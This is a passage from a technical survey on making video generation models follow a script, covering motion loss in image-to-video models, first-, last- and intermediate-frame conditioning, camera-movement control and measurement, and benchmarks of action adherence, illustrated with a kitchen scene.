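The scene does require objects to change, though, since the burner has to light and the towel has to leave the shelf and char. Few studies measure how often image-to-video models omit such changes. The closest is a test by Li and colleagues in which a hand had to pick up a yellow block and insert it into a hole. Given a photograph of the bench and a prompt, Wan 2.1 produced a usable clip 15 percent of the time. The task required millimetre precision, so some of the failures were probably near misses. Google's Veo 3.0 reached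 75 percent with the same kind of input, which suggests that the problem depends heavily on the model.

### Why motion shrinks

Image-to-video clips also tend to move too little. Zhao and colleagues traced this to a shortcut they called conditional image leakage. During training, the network receives a real video with noise added, along with the video's clean first frame, and learns to predict the original video. At the noisiest steps, the noise hides almost everything about the video, including its motion, but the first frame is still clear. Most frames of a short video look much like the first, so the network can keep its errors low by copying that frame. Generation begins with these noisy steps, so the copying results in a nearly static video.

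Researchers checked this explanation by adding noise to real videos and having image-to-video models predict the clean versions in one step. The more noise they added, the less the predicted videos moved compared with the originals. Models that let the user request a level of motion also consistently produced less than requested, whereas ordinary errors would sometimes have produced more.

Choi and colleagues measured the loss of motion in a newer model. They generated clips with the text-to-video version of Wan 2.1, then gave the first frames of those clips to the image-to-video version. The motion score, called dynamic degree in the VBench test suite, fell 18.6 percent, from 39.4 for text-to-video to 32.1 for image-to-video. Sharpness and smoothness hardly changed.

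One explanation for weak motion in the generated clips is the fine detail in the first-frame image. In Wan 2.1, the details of the still were already recognisable after the first of 50 denoising steps, before any large movement could take shape. Blurring the still more produced more motion, but the footage also came out blurry. Adaptive low-pass guidance therefore uses a blurred image for the early steps and the sharp one later. It keeps the sharp image in one of the guidance formula's three terms throughout, because blurring all three made the results less stable.

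Ge and colleagues see leakage as a form of overfitting. In training, the image is always the true first frame of a real video, but users supply images from anywhere. They trained a model with the usual stacked latents, cut its clips into four consecutive parts, and compared each part statistically with real footage. On videos from the training set, the clips began close to the real footage and gradually diverged, while on other videos they differed greatly from the start. This may matter for an AI-generated image of a kitchen, which was never the first frame of a real video, although the test used only frames from real videos.

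Ge and colleagues propose a model that subtracts an encoding of the first-frame image from the noisy latent, rather than giving the network a clean version to copy. The network therefore has to recover the image and the motion together. A separate input supplies the strength of fine details, such as lettering, but not enough information to copy them.

| Remedy | What changes | Reported motion | Drawback |
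|---|---|---|---|
| Later start (Zhao and colleagues) | Generation skips the noisiest steps | 51 → 71 for the model DynamiCrafter | Skipping too many steps spoils the picture |
| Noisy image in training (Zhao and colleagues) | The still gets noise, most of it at the noisiest steps | 32 → 72 for DynamiCrafter, against ordinary fine-tuning | More noise weakens the match with the still |
| Blurred image in early steps (Choi and colleagues) | No retraining, only a change to sampling | 33 percent more on average across several models | The user must be able to alter the sampling |
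| Subtracted image (Ge and colleagues) | The network never sees the full still | 53, against 45 for a Wan 2.1 model ten times larger | Requires training |

The scores in the first two rows use a different measure and can't be compared with the others. All the scores measure the amount of motion, regardless of what is moving. Zhao and colleagues noticed that when Stable Video Diffusion, a 2023 model, was set to produce high motion, it often moved the camera while the objects stayed fairly still. That model scored 52 in Ge and colleagues' comparison, almost as high as their own model. A kitchen clip in which the camera drifts but the towel stays still could therefore get a good motion score without following the script.

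These remedies require access to the model's weights or sampling process, which commercial services generally don't offer. Users of those services can instead choose a first frame in which the subject is poised to move, describe the movement explicitly, and generate several clips.

### Teaching the model to do without the image

Bu and colleagues tried to keep the benefits of a first frame without supplying one. They gave one copy of a model, the teacher, a good still and a detailed prompt, and gave a second copy, the student, only the original short prompt. The student took over the teacher's partly denoised video, continued alone for three steps, and then learned to match the direction the teacher would take from there.

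A more obvious method is to let the student generate its own video and have the teacher correct it. This failed because the teacher needs the still in the first position, but the student's later frames showed a different scene, so the teacher's corrections pulled them towards the still. The subject-consistency score fell from 0.97 to 0.52, which shows how strongly a clean first frame affects the frames after it.

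Bu and colleagues' method raised the score of Wan 2.2's text-to-video clips on VideoAlign, a model that predicts human preferences, from 0.53 to 1.88. But the clips' dynamic degree, a measure of motion, fell from 0.56 to 0.42, which Bu and colleagues attribute to steadier footage with fewer abrupt changes. The still image may not be the cause, since a rival method that taught the student model from detailed prompts alone lowered the figure to 0.40. A model trained with Bu and colleagues' method still generates a new kitchen for each clip, and the user cannot inspect the opening frame before the model generates the rest.

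### Fixing the last frame

If the model leaves out a change, the user can supply a last frame that shows the result. For the kitchen, this frame would show the kettle on a lit burner, the towel against it with one corner blackened, a thin column of smoke, a bare shelf and no woman. It is easiest to make by editing the approved first frame, which keeps the tiles and the hob in place. With a fixed camera, anything that shifts between the two images will seem to slide during the clip.

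In Li and colleagues' block test, adding a picture of the finished state raised Wan 2.1's share of usable clips from 15 to 46 percent. When a robot carried out the movement from the best of eight clips, as chosen by a vision-language model, the picture raised its success rate from 40 to 80 percent. Veo 3.0, which didn't accept last frames at the time, also reached 80 percent, and it produced a larger share of usable clips than Wan 2.1 did with the picture.

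Block insertion has one action, so the end state almost determines what happens. The kitchen scene has several actions, and many different sequences of events could lead to its last frame. The towel could fall while the woman is still there, or the burner could light without her touching the knob. The model could also match both the first and last frames by making her fade away.

### Adding keyframes in between

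VChain, a method by Huang and colleagues, uses intermediate images to show the stages of an event. It starts with a short prompt such as "A steel ball is dropped into water." GPT-4o infers the likely consequences and describes the opening scene, which gpt-image-1 draws. GPT-4o then uses the images so far to write an instruction for editing them into the next important moment. Each image must show a single stage, such as the start or peak of an event, and the process stops when the consequences are complete. Most prompts need three to six images.

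VChain treats each of these images as a single-frame video and briefly fine-tunes the text-to-video version of Wan 2.1 on the images and their captions, adjusting a small set of added weights. It then joins the captions in order to form the prompt for the clip. The fine-tuning shows the model what each stage looks like but doesn't fix the images to particular moments in the clip, so the order comes from the prompt.

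To test the method, 32 people rated clips of 20 simple events, such as an egg falling onto concrete or ice cream melting in the sun. The ratings, converted to percentages, were:

| Version | Match with prompt | Physics | Cause and effect | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 40 | 32 | 33 | 44 |
| Prompt expanded by GPT | 48 | 38 | 42 | 51 |
| Captions of the keyframes, no images | 55 | 44 | 48 | 53 |
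| Direct interpolation between keyframes | 43 | 33 | 34 | 29 |
| Full VChain | 68 | 58 | 62 | 66 |

About half of VChain's improvement in matching the prompt and showing cause and effect came from the captions alone, so it is worth describing each stage in words even without the images, as the end states in the kitchen script already do. Direct interpolation gave poor results. The images didn't line up exactly, and objects warped as the model moved from one to the next. Anyone who pins keyframes to a clip could run into the same problem.

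The evidence is limited because Huang and colleagues chose the 20 events themselves and used a small video model, with 1.3 billion parameters. They acknowledge that fine-tuning on stills can reduce motion, as using a first frame can. Repeated editing also made the images progressively smoother and yellower. The whole process took just under 12 minutes per clip, compared with about 3 for generating the clip alone.

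On a service that accepts first and last frames, the kitchen scene could instead become four clips, one for each beat. The user would need five stills, showing the kitchen at 0, 4, 7, 9 and 12 seconds, and each middle still would end one clip and start the next. This would fix when each beat ends, though some beats would have to run longer than in the script. Omni's 3-second minimum would lengthen only the towel's fall, while Veo's 4-second minimum would lengthen every beat after the first. The joins are well placed because the main action has finished at each one. The woman's hands are empty at the first, the kitchen is empty at the second, and the towel has landed at the third. A still doesn't record speed, so a join in the middle of the fall could make the towel hang in the air. To limit the yellowing that Huang and colleagues saw, the user could edit every still directly from the approved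 first frame.

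## Directing the camera

A user can control the camera in three ways. The simplest is to describe the movement in words, such as "slow pan left". Some models also accept a numerical path that gives the camera's position and direction in every frame, or a reference video whose camera movement the new clip copies. Google and ByteDance don't list numerical paths among the inputs of their current systems, so their users rely mostly on words.

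### The common movements

The definitions below draw on *CamChoreo* (2026), which sets out rules for labelling camera movement, and *Natural Language Camera Movement Understanding* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

| Movement | What the camera does | What changes in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Keeps its position and direction | Only things in the scene move |
| Pan | Turns left or right on the spot | In a pan left, new scenery enters from the left |
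| Tilt | Turns up or down on the spot | The view shifts vertically |
| Roll | Rotates around the line of the lens | The horizon tilts |
| Dolly (push in, pull out) | Travels forwards or backwards | Near objects change size faster than distant ones |
| Truck | Travels sideways | Near objects slide past distant ones |
| Pedestal (boom) | Travels up or down | The height of the horizon and the perspective change |
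| Zoom | Changes focal length without moving | Everything grows or shrinks by the same factor |
| Arc (orbit) | Circles a subject | Other sides of the subject come into view |
| Tracking (follow) | Keeps up with a moving subject | The background moves behind the subject |

People often confuse a zoom with a dolly because both enlarge the middle of the picture. Suppose the kettle is 2 metres from the camera and the tiles are 2.5 metres away. Zooming in to double the focal length makes both look twice as large. Dollying the camera 1 metre forward also doubles the kettle's size but enlarges the tiles only 1.67 times (2.5 / 1.5), so the kettle hides more of them. This difference in enlargement between near and distant objects is parallax, the clearest sign that a camera has travelled.

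Other terms depend on the point of reference. *Towards Understanding Camera Motions in Any Video* (Lin, Cen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a camera that looks straight down and descends. It moves forward along its own line of sight, but people may describe it as moving down. People also say a camera "follows" someone even when it is in front of them, moving backwards.

Lin and colleagues asked about 100 people to label camera movements. Those with film experience were over 15 percent more accurate than those without, and training improved both groups by 10 to 15 percent. An earlier dataset grouped pans with trucks, and dollies with zooms. A video model trained on captions with the same confusion would have trouble telling these movements apart, so a prompt should describe the physical movement as well as name it. For zooms, Tan and colleagues specified that the camera zooms "optically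 without moving through space".

### Giving the model a path

A camera path usually consists of a 3-by-4 table of numbers for each frame. Nine numbers describe the camera's rotation and three its position. CameraCtrl, a method that Hao He and colleagues published in 2024, converts these tables into a form that matches the layout of a picture:

1. For every pixel in every frame, the software computes the ray that runs from the camera through that pixel into the scene.
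2. It describes each ray with six numbers, known as Plücker coordinates. Three give the direction *d*, and three give the cross product *o* × *d*, where *o* is the camera's position.
3. A small encoder network turns these numbers into features and adds them to the layers of the video model that relate frames to one another.

If the camera starts at the origin, the central pixel has direction (0, 0, 1) and cross product (0, 0, 0). Moving the camera one unit to the right (a truck) leaves the direction unchanged but makes the cross product (0, −1, 0). Panning the camera at the origin changes the direction and leaves the cross product at zero. Zooming changes how widely the rays spread. Pans, trucks and zooms therefore give the model clearly different inputs, regardless of how people use the words.

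A recent successor, *TriMotion* (Shin, Song and colleagues, 2026), accepts all three kinds of instruction. One encoder processes the path tables, another processes a text description, and a third extracts the camera movement from a reference video. Each produces the same kind of sequence, which the software adds to the features in every transformer block. Shin and colleagues trained the encoders on 136,000 computer-rendered videos with known camera paths, along with text descriptions of those paths written by a language model. The encoders learned to produce matching sequences for the same movement.

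They also trained a network to estimate the camera movement from the video model's prediction of the finished latent, and penalised the video model when the estimate differed from the requested movement. Without that penalty, the rotation error rose from 0.95 to 1.23 and the translation error from 3.24 to 4.30.

Twenty viewers judged clips generated from a still image for ten examples. They said the clip followed the target camera movement in 86.5 percent of cases with a path, 82.5 percent with a reference video and 81 percent with text. CamI2V, an earlier path-based model, scored 78.5 percent. Text did well partly because the descriptions came from the actual paths and covered changes of direction and speed, which is much more detail than a user gives by typing "slow pan left". Even these descriptions lost some precision. When Shin and colleagues reconstructed paths from the encoders' output,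 the translation error was about five times as large for text as for paths.

*LAMP* (2025) converts a written instruction into a short program of camera movements, then calculates an exact camera path from the program. The user could inspect and correct the path before generating the video.

*Probing into Camera Control of Video Models* (2026) presents a method for controlling the camera path without large-scale fine-tuning, though its camera movement is slightly less accurate than that of fine-tuned models. A model that follows the camera path more closely may match the text less well. On 26 static scenes, *Autoregressive View Model* (2026) reports a camera-control score of 70.67 for its model. The best of the world models in the comparison, which generate scenes that a user can move through, scored 3.91, but all of those world models matched the text better.

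### Measuring how the camera moved

If the requested path is known, a program can recover the camera's path from the finished clip and compare the two. It matches details such as the corners of tiles across frames and works out which camera positions would explain their movement. The rotation error for one frame is the angle between the requested rotation R₁ and the recovered rotation R₂:

rotation error = arccos((trace(R₁ᵀR₂) − 1) / 2)

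The trace is the sum of the three numbers on the matrix's diagonal. If the camera points 10 degrees away from the requested direction, the trace is 2.97 and the formula gives 10 degrees. The translation error is the distance between the requested and recovered positions. A third measure, camera motion consistency, combines rotation and position.

A video doesn't reveal absolute distances, since a doll's-house kitchen filmed from close up can look full-sized. Researchers therefore have to rescale the camera paths they recover from videos before comparing positions. They also use different programs to recover the paths, so error figures from different papers are rarely comparable.

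*UniCaMo* (2026) measures camera errors on 300 clips from RealEstate10K, a widely used collection of property videos in which little moves except the camera. Good results on these clips may not carry over to a kitchen with a person, a falling towel and smoke. For clips in which both the camera and the objects move, the paper reports finding no suitable benchmark and uses 300 videos assembled for the study.

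When the instruction is in words, people or software can label the camera movement instead. Tan and colleagues tested this on 1,179 Veo 3.1 clips, with four possible answers for each. Mega-SaM and ViPE in the table are programs that recover camera paths.

| Correct labels, in percent | Trained people | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mega-SaM | ViPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 99 | 92 | 96 | 68 |
| Pan, tilt and roll | 98 | 62 | 76 | 52 |
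| Dolly, truck and pedestal | 98 | 74 | 62 | 79 |
| Zoom | 96 | 69 | – | – |
| Arc | 100 | 56 | – | – |
| Tracking | 98 | 85 | – | – |

The human scores are somewhat inflated because reviewers had already removed clips with unclear movement. Path-recovery programs often assume a constant focal length, so they are unsuitable for zooms.

### How well current models follow camera instructions

Tan and colleagues made these clips by giving Veo 3.1 a prompt for each one that asked for a single movement. Reviewers relabelled or discarded the failures, and a language model rewrote the prompts for a second attempt. Zooms, arcs and clockwise rolls were the hardest to obtain. Requests for a zoom often produced a static shot or a dolly, and many for a clockwise roll produced an anticlockwise one. Tan and colleagues don't report failure rates for each movement.

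Rare movements may be harder because the models have seen few examples. *Extrapolating and Decoupling Image-to-Video Generation Models* (2025) reports that in the training data of DynamiCrafter, an older open model, pans in each direction made up about 7 percent and zoom-outs only 0.26 percent. The paper links the model's poor zoom-outs to this shortage. Veo's training data isn't public, so the same explanation for its zooms is a guess.

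*OmniCamera* (2026) reports that a standard version of Wan, an open model, carried out the requested camera movement in 31.4 percent of cases. Wan2.2-Fun-Camera, a version specialised for camera control, did so in 68.8 percent, but it handled only simple movements such as pans and tilts. Combined movements are harder, and in *CT-1* (2026) prompts such as "tracks backward while trucking right" often produced an almost motionless camera.

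ByteDance Seed's *Seedance 2.0* (2026) reports the broadest comparison of commercial systems. Evaluators rated clips from 1 to 5 on how well they followed the prompt, with 3 or more counting as usable.

| System | Advanced camera movement, from text | Advanced camera movement, from a still | Combined shot instructions, from a still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 3.46 | 3.14 | 3.53 |
| Kling 3.0 | 2.85 | 2.43 | 2.93 |
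| Kling 2.6 | 2.69 | 2.86 | 2.43 |
| Wan 2.6 | – | 2.71 | 2.93 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 2.50 | – | – |
| Veo 3.1 | 2.40 | 2.33 | 3.00 |

ByteDance Seed tested its own model against competitors, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. The samples also seem small. Most average ratings for advanced movement are multiples of one thirteenth for text inputs and one seventh for still images, which suggests about 13 and 7 clips per system. With seven clips, a difference of 0.3 between averages amounts to two rating points in total. The comparison predates Seedance 2.5, Kling 4.0 and Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash. Still, every competitor averaged below 3 on advanced movement, which fits the difficulties Tan and colleagues had with Veo.

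### Training a model to complete an orbit

*DesignOrbit* (Tsai, Davis and Hariharan, 2026) shows how far training can improve a single difficult movement. Architects often have only one picture of a planned building, and the researchers wanted a video model to circle the building and return to the starting view. They used Wan 2.1 in a version that accepts a first and a last frame. To pass their check, an 81-frame clip had to meet four criteria:

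1. COLMAP, a program that reconstructs scenes and camera paths, can place all 81 frames in one scene.
2. The camera positions cover at least 351 degrees of the circle.
3. At least 90 percent of the steps between frames go in the same direction.
4. The camera stays at a similar distance from the centre, with a standard deviation of no more than 30 percent of the average distance.

Coverage is 360 degrees minus the largest gap between neighbouring positions. In a perfect orbit, the last frame repeats the first, leaving 80 positions 4.5 degrees apart, so coverage is 355.5 degrees. The 351-degree threshold allows a gap of 9 degrees, which is the gap left by one missing position.

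None of about 300 clips from the untuned model passed. If the clips were independent, we can be 95 percent confident that the true success rate is below about 1 percent. The camera barely moved in most clips. Identical first and last frames may contribute to this, because a still camera also ends where it began. However, a version of Wan that took only a first frame covered just 42 degrees on average, so the last frame can't be the whole explanation.

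The researchers then trained the model in three stages:

- **Stage I:** They rendered simple 3D buildings from a full circle of positions and used a video model to fill in the surroundings. About 300 of 2,160 clips passed the check, and they fine-tuned Wan on those.
- **Stage II:** The Stage I model generated about 3,125 clips of more varied buildings, of which about 300 passed. The researchers trained the original Wan again on these and the Stage I clips together.
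- **Stage III:** The Stage II model generated eight clips for each of 360 inputs. The researchers paired the clip with the most coverage with the one with the least, and trained the model to favour the better clip in each pair. This method is called direct preference optimisation.

They evaluated each stage on about 190 architectural clips, using only the first two criteria:

| Model | Complete orbits, 832 × 480 | Average coverage, 832 × 480 | Complete orbits, 480 × 320 |
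|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Wan 2.1 | 0% | 26° | 0% |
| After Stage I | 11.7% | 301° | 13.8% |
| After Stage II | 16.5% | 318° | 16.5% |
| After Stage III | 92.6% | 349° | 86.2% |

After Stage I, most clips covered much of the circle but did not complete a full orbit. Stage III helped so much partly because the model could learn from these incomplete orbits. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the Stage II model only on clips that passed, the rate reached 40.4 percent.

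The selection criteria also mattered. A model trained on Stage II clips chosen only by whether COLMAP could place every frame completed 3.7 percent of orbits. A scene is easiest to reconstruct consistently when the camera hardly moves, so this criterion does little to filter out nearly static shots.

At the lower resolution, the best competing model completed 25 percent of orbits. The final DesignOrbit model completed 69.8 percent of orbits around other subjects, such as vehicles and playgrounds. However, it always orbits and accepts no other camera instructions. A successful COLMAP reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that the building looks right. DimensionX, a competing model, flattened the unseen sides of buildings, but COLMAP still reconstructed plenty of points from its videos.

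### Keeping the kitchen camera still

Static shots are a common request, accounting for 63.9 percent of the labels for camera motion and speed in *UniVBench*, a benchmark for video models. In the kitchen scene, the main risk is that the camera will follow the woman as she leaves or slowly push in on the towel.

For static shots, Tan and colleagues began the prompt with "In a static shot with no camera movement" and ended it by repeating that the frame remained still. They didn't compare this wording with others, but it is easy to adopt. Because the kitchen contains action, the ending should refer to the camera rather than the frame:

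> In a static shot with no camera movement, the woman sets the kettle on the burner. [The remaining beats follow.] The camera stays in exactly the same position, with the same framing, until the end.

The prompt should also avoid verbs such as "follow" and "reveal", which suggest that the camera moves. With a path-controlled model, the user can set the same position, rotation and focal length for every frame. Supplying a last frame edited from the first also helps, though the camera could still drift and return between the two.

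To check the clip, a viewer can switch rapidly between the first frame and later ones and watch the edges of the hob and shelf. Software can do this more precisely. *VBench-2.0* (2025) identifies most camera movements by comparing the positions of points near the edges of the picture at the start and end. For the kitchen, the software should track the corners of tiles, the ends of the shelf and the edge of the worktop, and ignore the woman, the towel, the flame and the smoke. It should compare every frame with the first, because comparing only the start and end would miss a camera that moved and came back.

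If all the points shift sideways together, the camera has probably panned. If they spread out from the centre, it has zoomed in or moved forward. In a picture 1,280 pixels wide, enlarging the view by 2 percent moves a point that is 600 pixels from the centre by 12 pixels, which is easy to measure. The tolerance should allow for jitter too small to see, and the user can set it by measuring the movement in a few clips that people have judged static.

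Asking a vision-language model whether the camera moved is less reliable. Tan and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro 48 clips with a slow push-in that people could see, and asked it to choose between "push in" and "static". It chose correctly for 29 percent of them, which is worse than guessing, and giving it four frames per second instead of one made no difference. Lin and colleagues found that older path-recovery programs often fail when the camera stays still or only rotates, because there is no parallax, so a failed reconstruction isn't evidence of movement.

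Editing software can undo a slight pan, roll or zoom by shifting, rotating or scaling the frames, though this crops the edges. It can't fully undo a dolly or a truck, because those moves change where the kettle appears against the tiles behind it.

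## Getting the requested action performed

For actions, adherence means that the right person or thing does what the script asks, to the right object, and that the result follows. A clip can fail at this even if it shows the right kitchen from the right angle. Adherence is separate from physical plausibility, which is whether the movement could happen in the real world. If the script moves a towel from a shelf to a burner, a clip in which the towel passes through a kettle on the way follows the script but is physically impossible, while a clip in which the towel stays on the shelf is plausible but useless because the requested action never happens.

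### How actions go wrong

When a scene has two people, the model may give an action to the wrong one. Image models make the same mistake, so it can already appear in the first frame. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) uses prompts such as "The director is standing and the model is sitting" and shows that naming the two people in the opposite order can swap their roles. *Role Bias in Diffusion Models* (2025) links confusion about who performs an action and who receives it to unusual pairings. Relations among three things, such as a puppy throwing a ball to a boy, still failed after fine-tuning. According to *ActionParty* (2026), which trains a video model on 46 two-dimensional games, it is harder to link each action to the right character when characters look identical. Giving people different clothes and clearly separate positions in the first frame is therefore a sensible precaution.

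Automatic checks can easily miss this error. *ActionLens* (2026) tested 16 vision-language models on what each of two people in a video was doing, and 13 picked the other person's action more often than expected by chance.

A model may also show only part of the requested action. *Rethinking Video Generation Model for the Embodied World* (2026) lists frequent failures in generated videos of robots. In some, the robot reaches for an object without grasping it, or only touches something it should wipe. In others, objects move with the gripper although nothing touches them, or appear and disappear without cause.

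### Why unusual events are harder

Video models learn mostly from footage of common events, so when a prompt asks for a rare one, they often generate something more ordinary. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PhyWorldBench*, asked for a glass of wine with reversed gravity and got a still image of a normal glass. In another clip, a glass fell from a table and didn't break. They note that the model often generates a more reasonable event than the one requested, so the result doesn't look like a failed attempt.

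Sudden changes are especially difficult. Gu and colleagues wrote 20 pairs of prompts, each with an abrupt change and a softened version of it, and gave them to 12 models. People judged the change correct in 22.1 percent of the abrupt clips and 42.1 percent of the softened ones. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current rates are probably higher.

*BRITE* (Tilak, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models on 100 implausible prompts, such as a barking cat, a toddler instructing a parent, or shattered glass reassembling itself. Each model made one clip per prompt. Two people answered 1,364 yes-or-no questions about whether the clips showed what the prompts asked for, and gave the model the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases. On average, the models passed 90 percent of the questions about subjects and 94 percent of those about surroundings, but only 59 percent of those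 about actions. In a typical failure, a model might show a convincing snail moving at its usual speed when the prompt asked for a fast one.

Runway Gen-4.5 had the highest overall score (0.84), followed by Sora 2 (0.77) and Veo 3.1 (0.76). However, it produces no sound, so its score leaves out the audio questions, on which the other models did badly. On actions alone, Sora 2 led with 0.65, ahead of Runway (0.61), Veo 3.1 (0.58), Qwen 3 Max (0.56) and PixVerse 5.5 (0.55). Tilak and colleagues didn't run the same test with ordinary prompts, so it is unclear how much of the gap between subject and action scores is due to the requests being strange.

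Repeating the prompt is an inefficient way to get a rare event. If 2 percent of clips show the event, a user who generates 40 clips has a 55 percent chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). *StressDream* (2026) adjusts the starting noise step by step, using a vision-language model's judgement of each result. In a small test on five rare driving events, such as collisions, 20 of these steps gave a better match than the best of 40 random clips. The method works only with open models.

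### Household tasks from a first-person image

Video models also have trouble with ordinary actions, which are most of what people want. For *EGO2ACT*, Irawan, Parlambang and colleagues (2026) photographed 110 real scenes from a first-person view and paired each photograph with a goal, such as packing a capped toothpaste tube and a folded toothbrush into a travel case. The prompt stated the goal but not the steps. Six models made three clips of each task. People also recorded themselves doing each task three times correctly and three times incorrectly.

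Three raters, who didn't know which model had made each clip, scored the videos for 25 of the tasks, or 75 clips per model. They applied two series of checks to each step of a task, and stopped each series at the first failure:

- **Task:** The action starts, the interaction takes place, and the end state is right.
- **Physics:** The object stays the same object, it moves for a valid reason, the contact is plausible, and the result is stable.

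The combined score for a clip is the square root of the product of its task and physics scores, so a clip that completes the task (100) with poor physics (25) gets 50.

| Video source | Task | Physics | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, task done incorrectly | 59.6 | 94.1 | 73.4 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 67.8 | 63.0 | 64.0 |
| Kling 3 Pro | 59.3 | 64.2 | 59.6 |
| MiniMax H3 | 61.2 | 55.8 | 55.3 |
| Grok Imagine 1.5 | 56.6 | 47.9 | 49.9 |
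| Wan 2.7 | 55.5 | 41.4 | 44.3 |
| Cosmos 3 | 16.9 | 5.2 | 3.9 |

Seedance completed more of the tasks than the people who performed them incorrectly, but its physics was far worse. The models' videos showed containers being used without being opened, objects passing through closed lids, or cuts straight to the finished state. In some, a surface was wiped but the marks stayed on it.

The type of action mattered more for task completion than clutter or the number of objects. Task completion was 38.6 percent for steps like attaching or connecting things, compared with 51.1 percent for moving or arranging them. It was slightly lower for longer tasks (correlation −0.29), but models often failed short ones too.

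The test is harder than following a script because the models had to work out the steps themselves and had less time than people needed. Successful human recordings had a median length of 20.4 seconds, while the models' clips could last at most 15 seconds, or 10 for Wan 2.7. The time limit may therefore explain some of the skipped steps.

### Checking the process as well as the result

A clip can reach the right end state through implausible steps, so *WorldReasonBench* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests both the end state and the steps. Each of its 436 cases has a first frame, an instruction (such as asking what happens when a person quickly pulls away a tablecloth), and five to seven questions with known answers. Some questions concern what is visible, and others concern the order of events or their cause. A vision-language model answers the questions from the clip, and a language model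 compares its answers with the expected ones.

The main score combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on the questions about order and cause:

score = (overall accuracy)^0.8 × (process accuracy)^0.2

A model loses points if it reaches the right final image through the wrong steps. Seedance 2.0 answered 41.2 percent of all questions correctly and about 34.6 percent of the process questions, for a combined score of 39.8.

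| Model | Overall score | Scenes centred on people | Process accuracy ÷ overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 39.8 | 35.9 | 0.84 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 35.3 | 35.1 | 0.91 |
| Sora 2 | 34.3 | 44.7 | 0.86 |
| Kling | 32.7 | 32.5 | 0.82 |
| Wan 2.6 | 32.4 | 34.5 | 0.71 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 (best open model) | 17.9 | 8.1 | 0.56 |

The other five open models scored between 14.4 and 17.5 overall. The open models did particularly badly on the process questions, so they are weaker at showing how events unfold than at showing how things look. The ranking closely matched people's preferences between pairs of clips (rank correlation 0.955).

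The overall scores understate how well the models perform simple actions, because the test includes logic puzzles, diagrams and data reading, which were the hardest categories. Still, The Decoder's *New benchmark confirms AI video generators look stunning but still can't reason* shows that simple mechanisms also went wrong. In one example, Veo 3.1 animated a double row of dominoes in a physically impossible way.

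### When adherence and physics come apart

The clearest recent comparison of adherence with plausibility comes from Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PVBench*. They wrote 600 scenes, each in a text-only version and a version with a first frame, and had six models generate 10-second clips of both. A vision-language model scored most aspects of adherence. For most of the physics, specialised programs measured positions, speeds and shapes in the clip and checked them against physical laws. These are the results with a first frame, out of 100:

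| Model | Following the prompt and image | Actions, causes and common sense | Mechanics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 96.8 | 79.7 | 29.0 |
| MiniMax H3 | 92.8 | 79.9 | 20.1 |
| Wan 2.2 | 88.6 | 55.1 | 23.6 |
| Wan 2.1 | 84.6 | 41.1 | 24.0 |
| LingBot-Video | 80.2 | 61.8 | 26.8 |
| SANA-Video 2.0 | 56.0 | 22.9 | 19.5 |

The mechanics column covers stability, forces, momentum and energy. Mechanics scores are low and close together, even though the models differ greatly in how well they follow the prompt.

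The scoring methods account for part of the gap between 96.8 and 29.0. When Chen and colleagues had a vision-language model score the same physical properties that the programs scored, it gave top marks 73.7 percent of the time, and its scores barely correlated with people's (0.14, compared with 0.84 for the programs). The adherence scores may be similarly inflated, so it is safer to compare models within a column than to compare one column with another.

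In the paired scenes, adding a first frame raised the six models' average score for following the prompt and image from 74.3 to 83.2, but it did not improve the actions. The score for actions, causes and common sense fell slightly, from 59.8 to 56.8, and the score for mechanics barely changed, from 23.6 to 23.8.

ByteDance's Seedance models came first overall in the tests by Irawan et al., Wu et al. and Chen et al., so they are the strongest documented choice for actions. But none of these tests included Gemini Omni Flash, and only Chen et al. tested Seedance 2.5. Every model tested had difficulty with contact between objects and the effects of forces.

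### What helps

OpenAI and Google advise **describing visible movements**, and some experimental evidence supports this. Wu and colleagues tested the same cases with prompts that gave only a general intention and with prompts that gave explicit hints about what should happen. The hints raised Sora 2's accuracy from 35.1 to 45.4 percent, and that of five open models by 10 to 15 percentage points. Part of the gain comes from including the answer in the prompt, which a script is supposed to do.

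Describing an event's physical consequences in the prompt seems to help more than narrating it vividly. Gu and colleagues tested three kinds of prompt on seven open models. On average, the clips followed physics in 12.9 percent of cases when the prompt gave only the event, 15.3 percent when it added the natural consequences, and 14.2 percent when it was a vivid narrative. Adding consequences helped all seven models, but only slightly.

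The case for **one main action per shot** rests mostly on the model makers' advice. As indirect evidence, Gu and colleagues found that prompts with several interacting forces or collisions succeeded in 12 percent of clips, compared with 18 percent for simpler versions. Pika 2.0, the best model in their test, succeeded in 15 percent of clips for the complex prompts and 40 percent for the simpler ones. Task length had only a weak effect in the household tests, which suggests that the difficulty of each action matters as well as the number of actions.

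**Stating the end state in words.** *SemComp-Bench* (Tu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether clips reached a requested outcome, such as a finished knot, in 60 cases. Three open text-to-video models were given a brief instruction and a detailed one that described the end state. With the detailed instruction, the share of clips that showed the outcome rose from 39 to 89 percent for Wan 2.2 and from 55 to 83 percent for HunyuanVideo 1.5, but stayed at 57 percent for CogVideoX 1.5. The detailed instructions also described the background, the lighting and sometimes the steps, so describing the end state may not explain the whole increase.

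Asking for an outcome can also lead the model to skip the action. In the same test, Seedance 2.0, given a starting image, reached the outcome in 84 percent of clips, but only 20 percent also kept the right objects throughout and avoided abrupt scene changes. The best model, HunyuanVideo 1.5, scored 38 percent. A script should therefore describe the movement that leads to the end state and specify a single continuous shot.

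Adding a last frame that shows the end state can make the action clearer, but it has a similar drawback, because it can also cause more abrupt cuts and dissolves. *Bootstrapping Video Interaction Generation with Synthetic State Transitions* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on clips of 191 interactions made with Wan 2.1. Compared with a first frame alone, adding a last frame raised people's ratings for the clarity of the action from 2.64 to 2.96 out of 5, and for cause and effect from 2.36 to 2.64. The rate of abrupt cuts and dissolves rose from 13 to 66 percent.

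Jang and colleagues reduced this problem by combining two versions of the model at every denoising step, one that knows the last frame and one that doesn't:

direction = (1 − W) × direction(both images) + W × direction(first image only)

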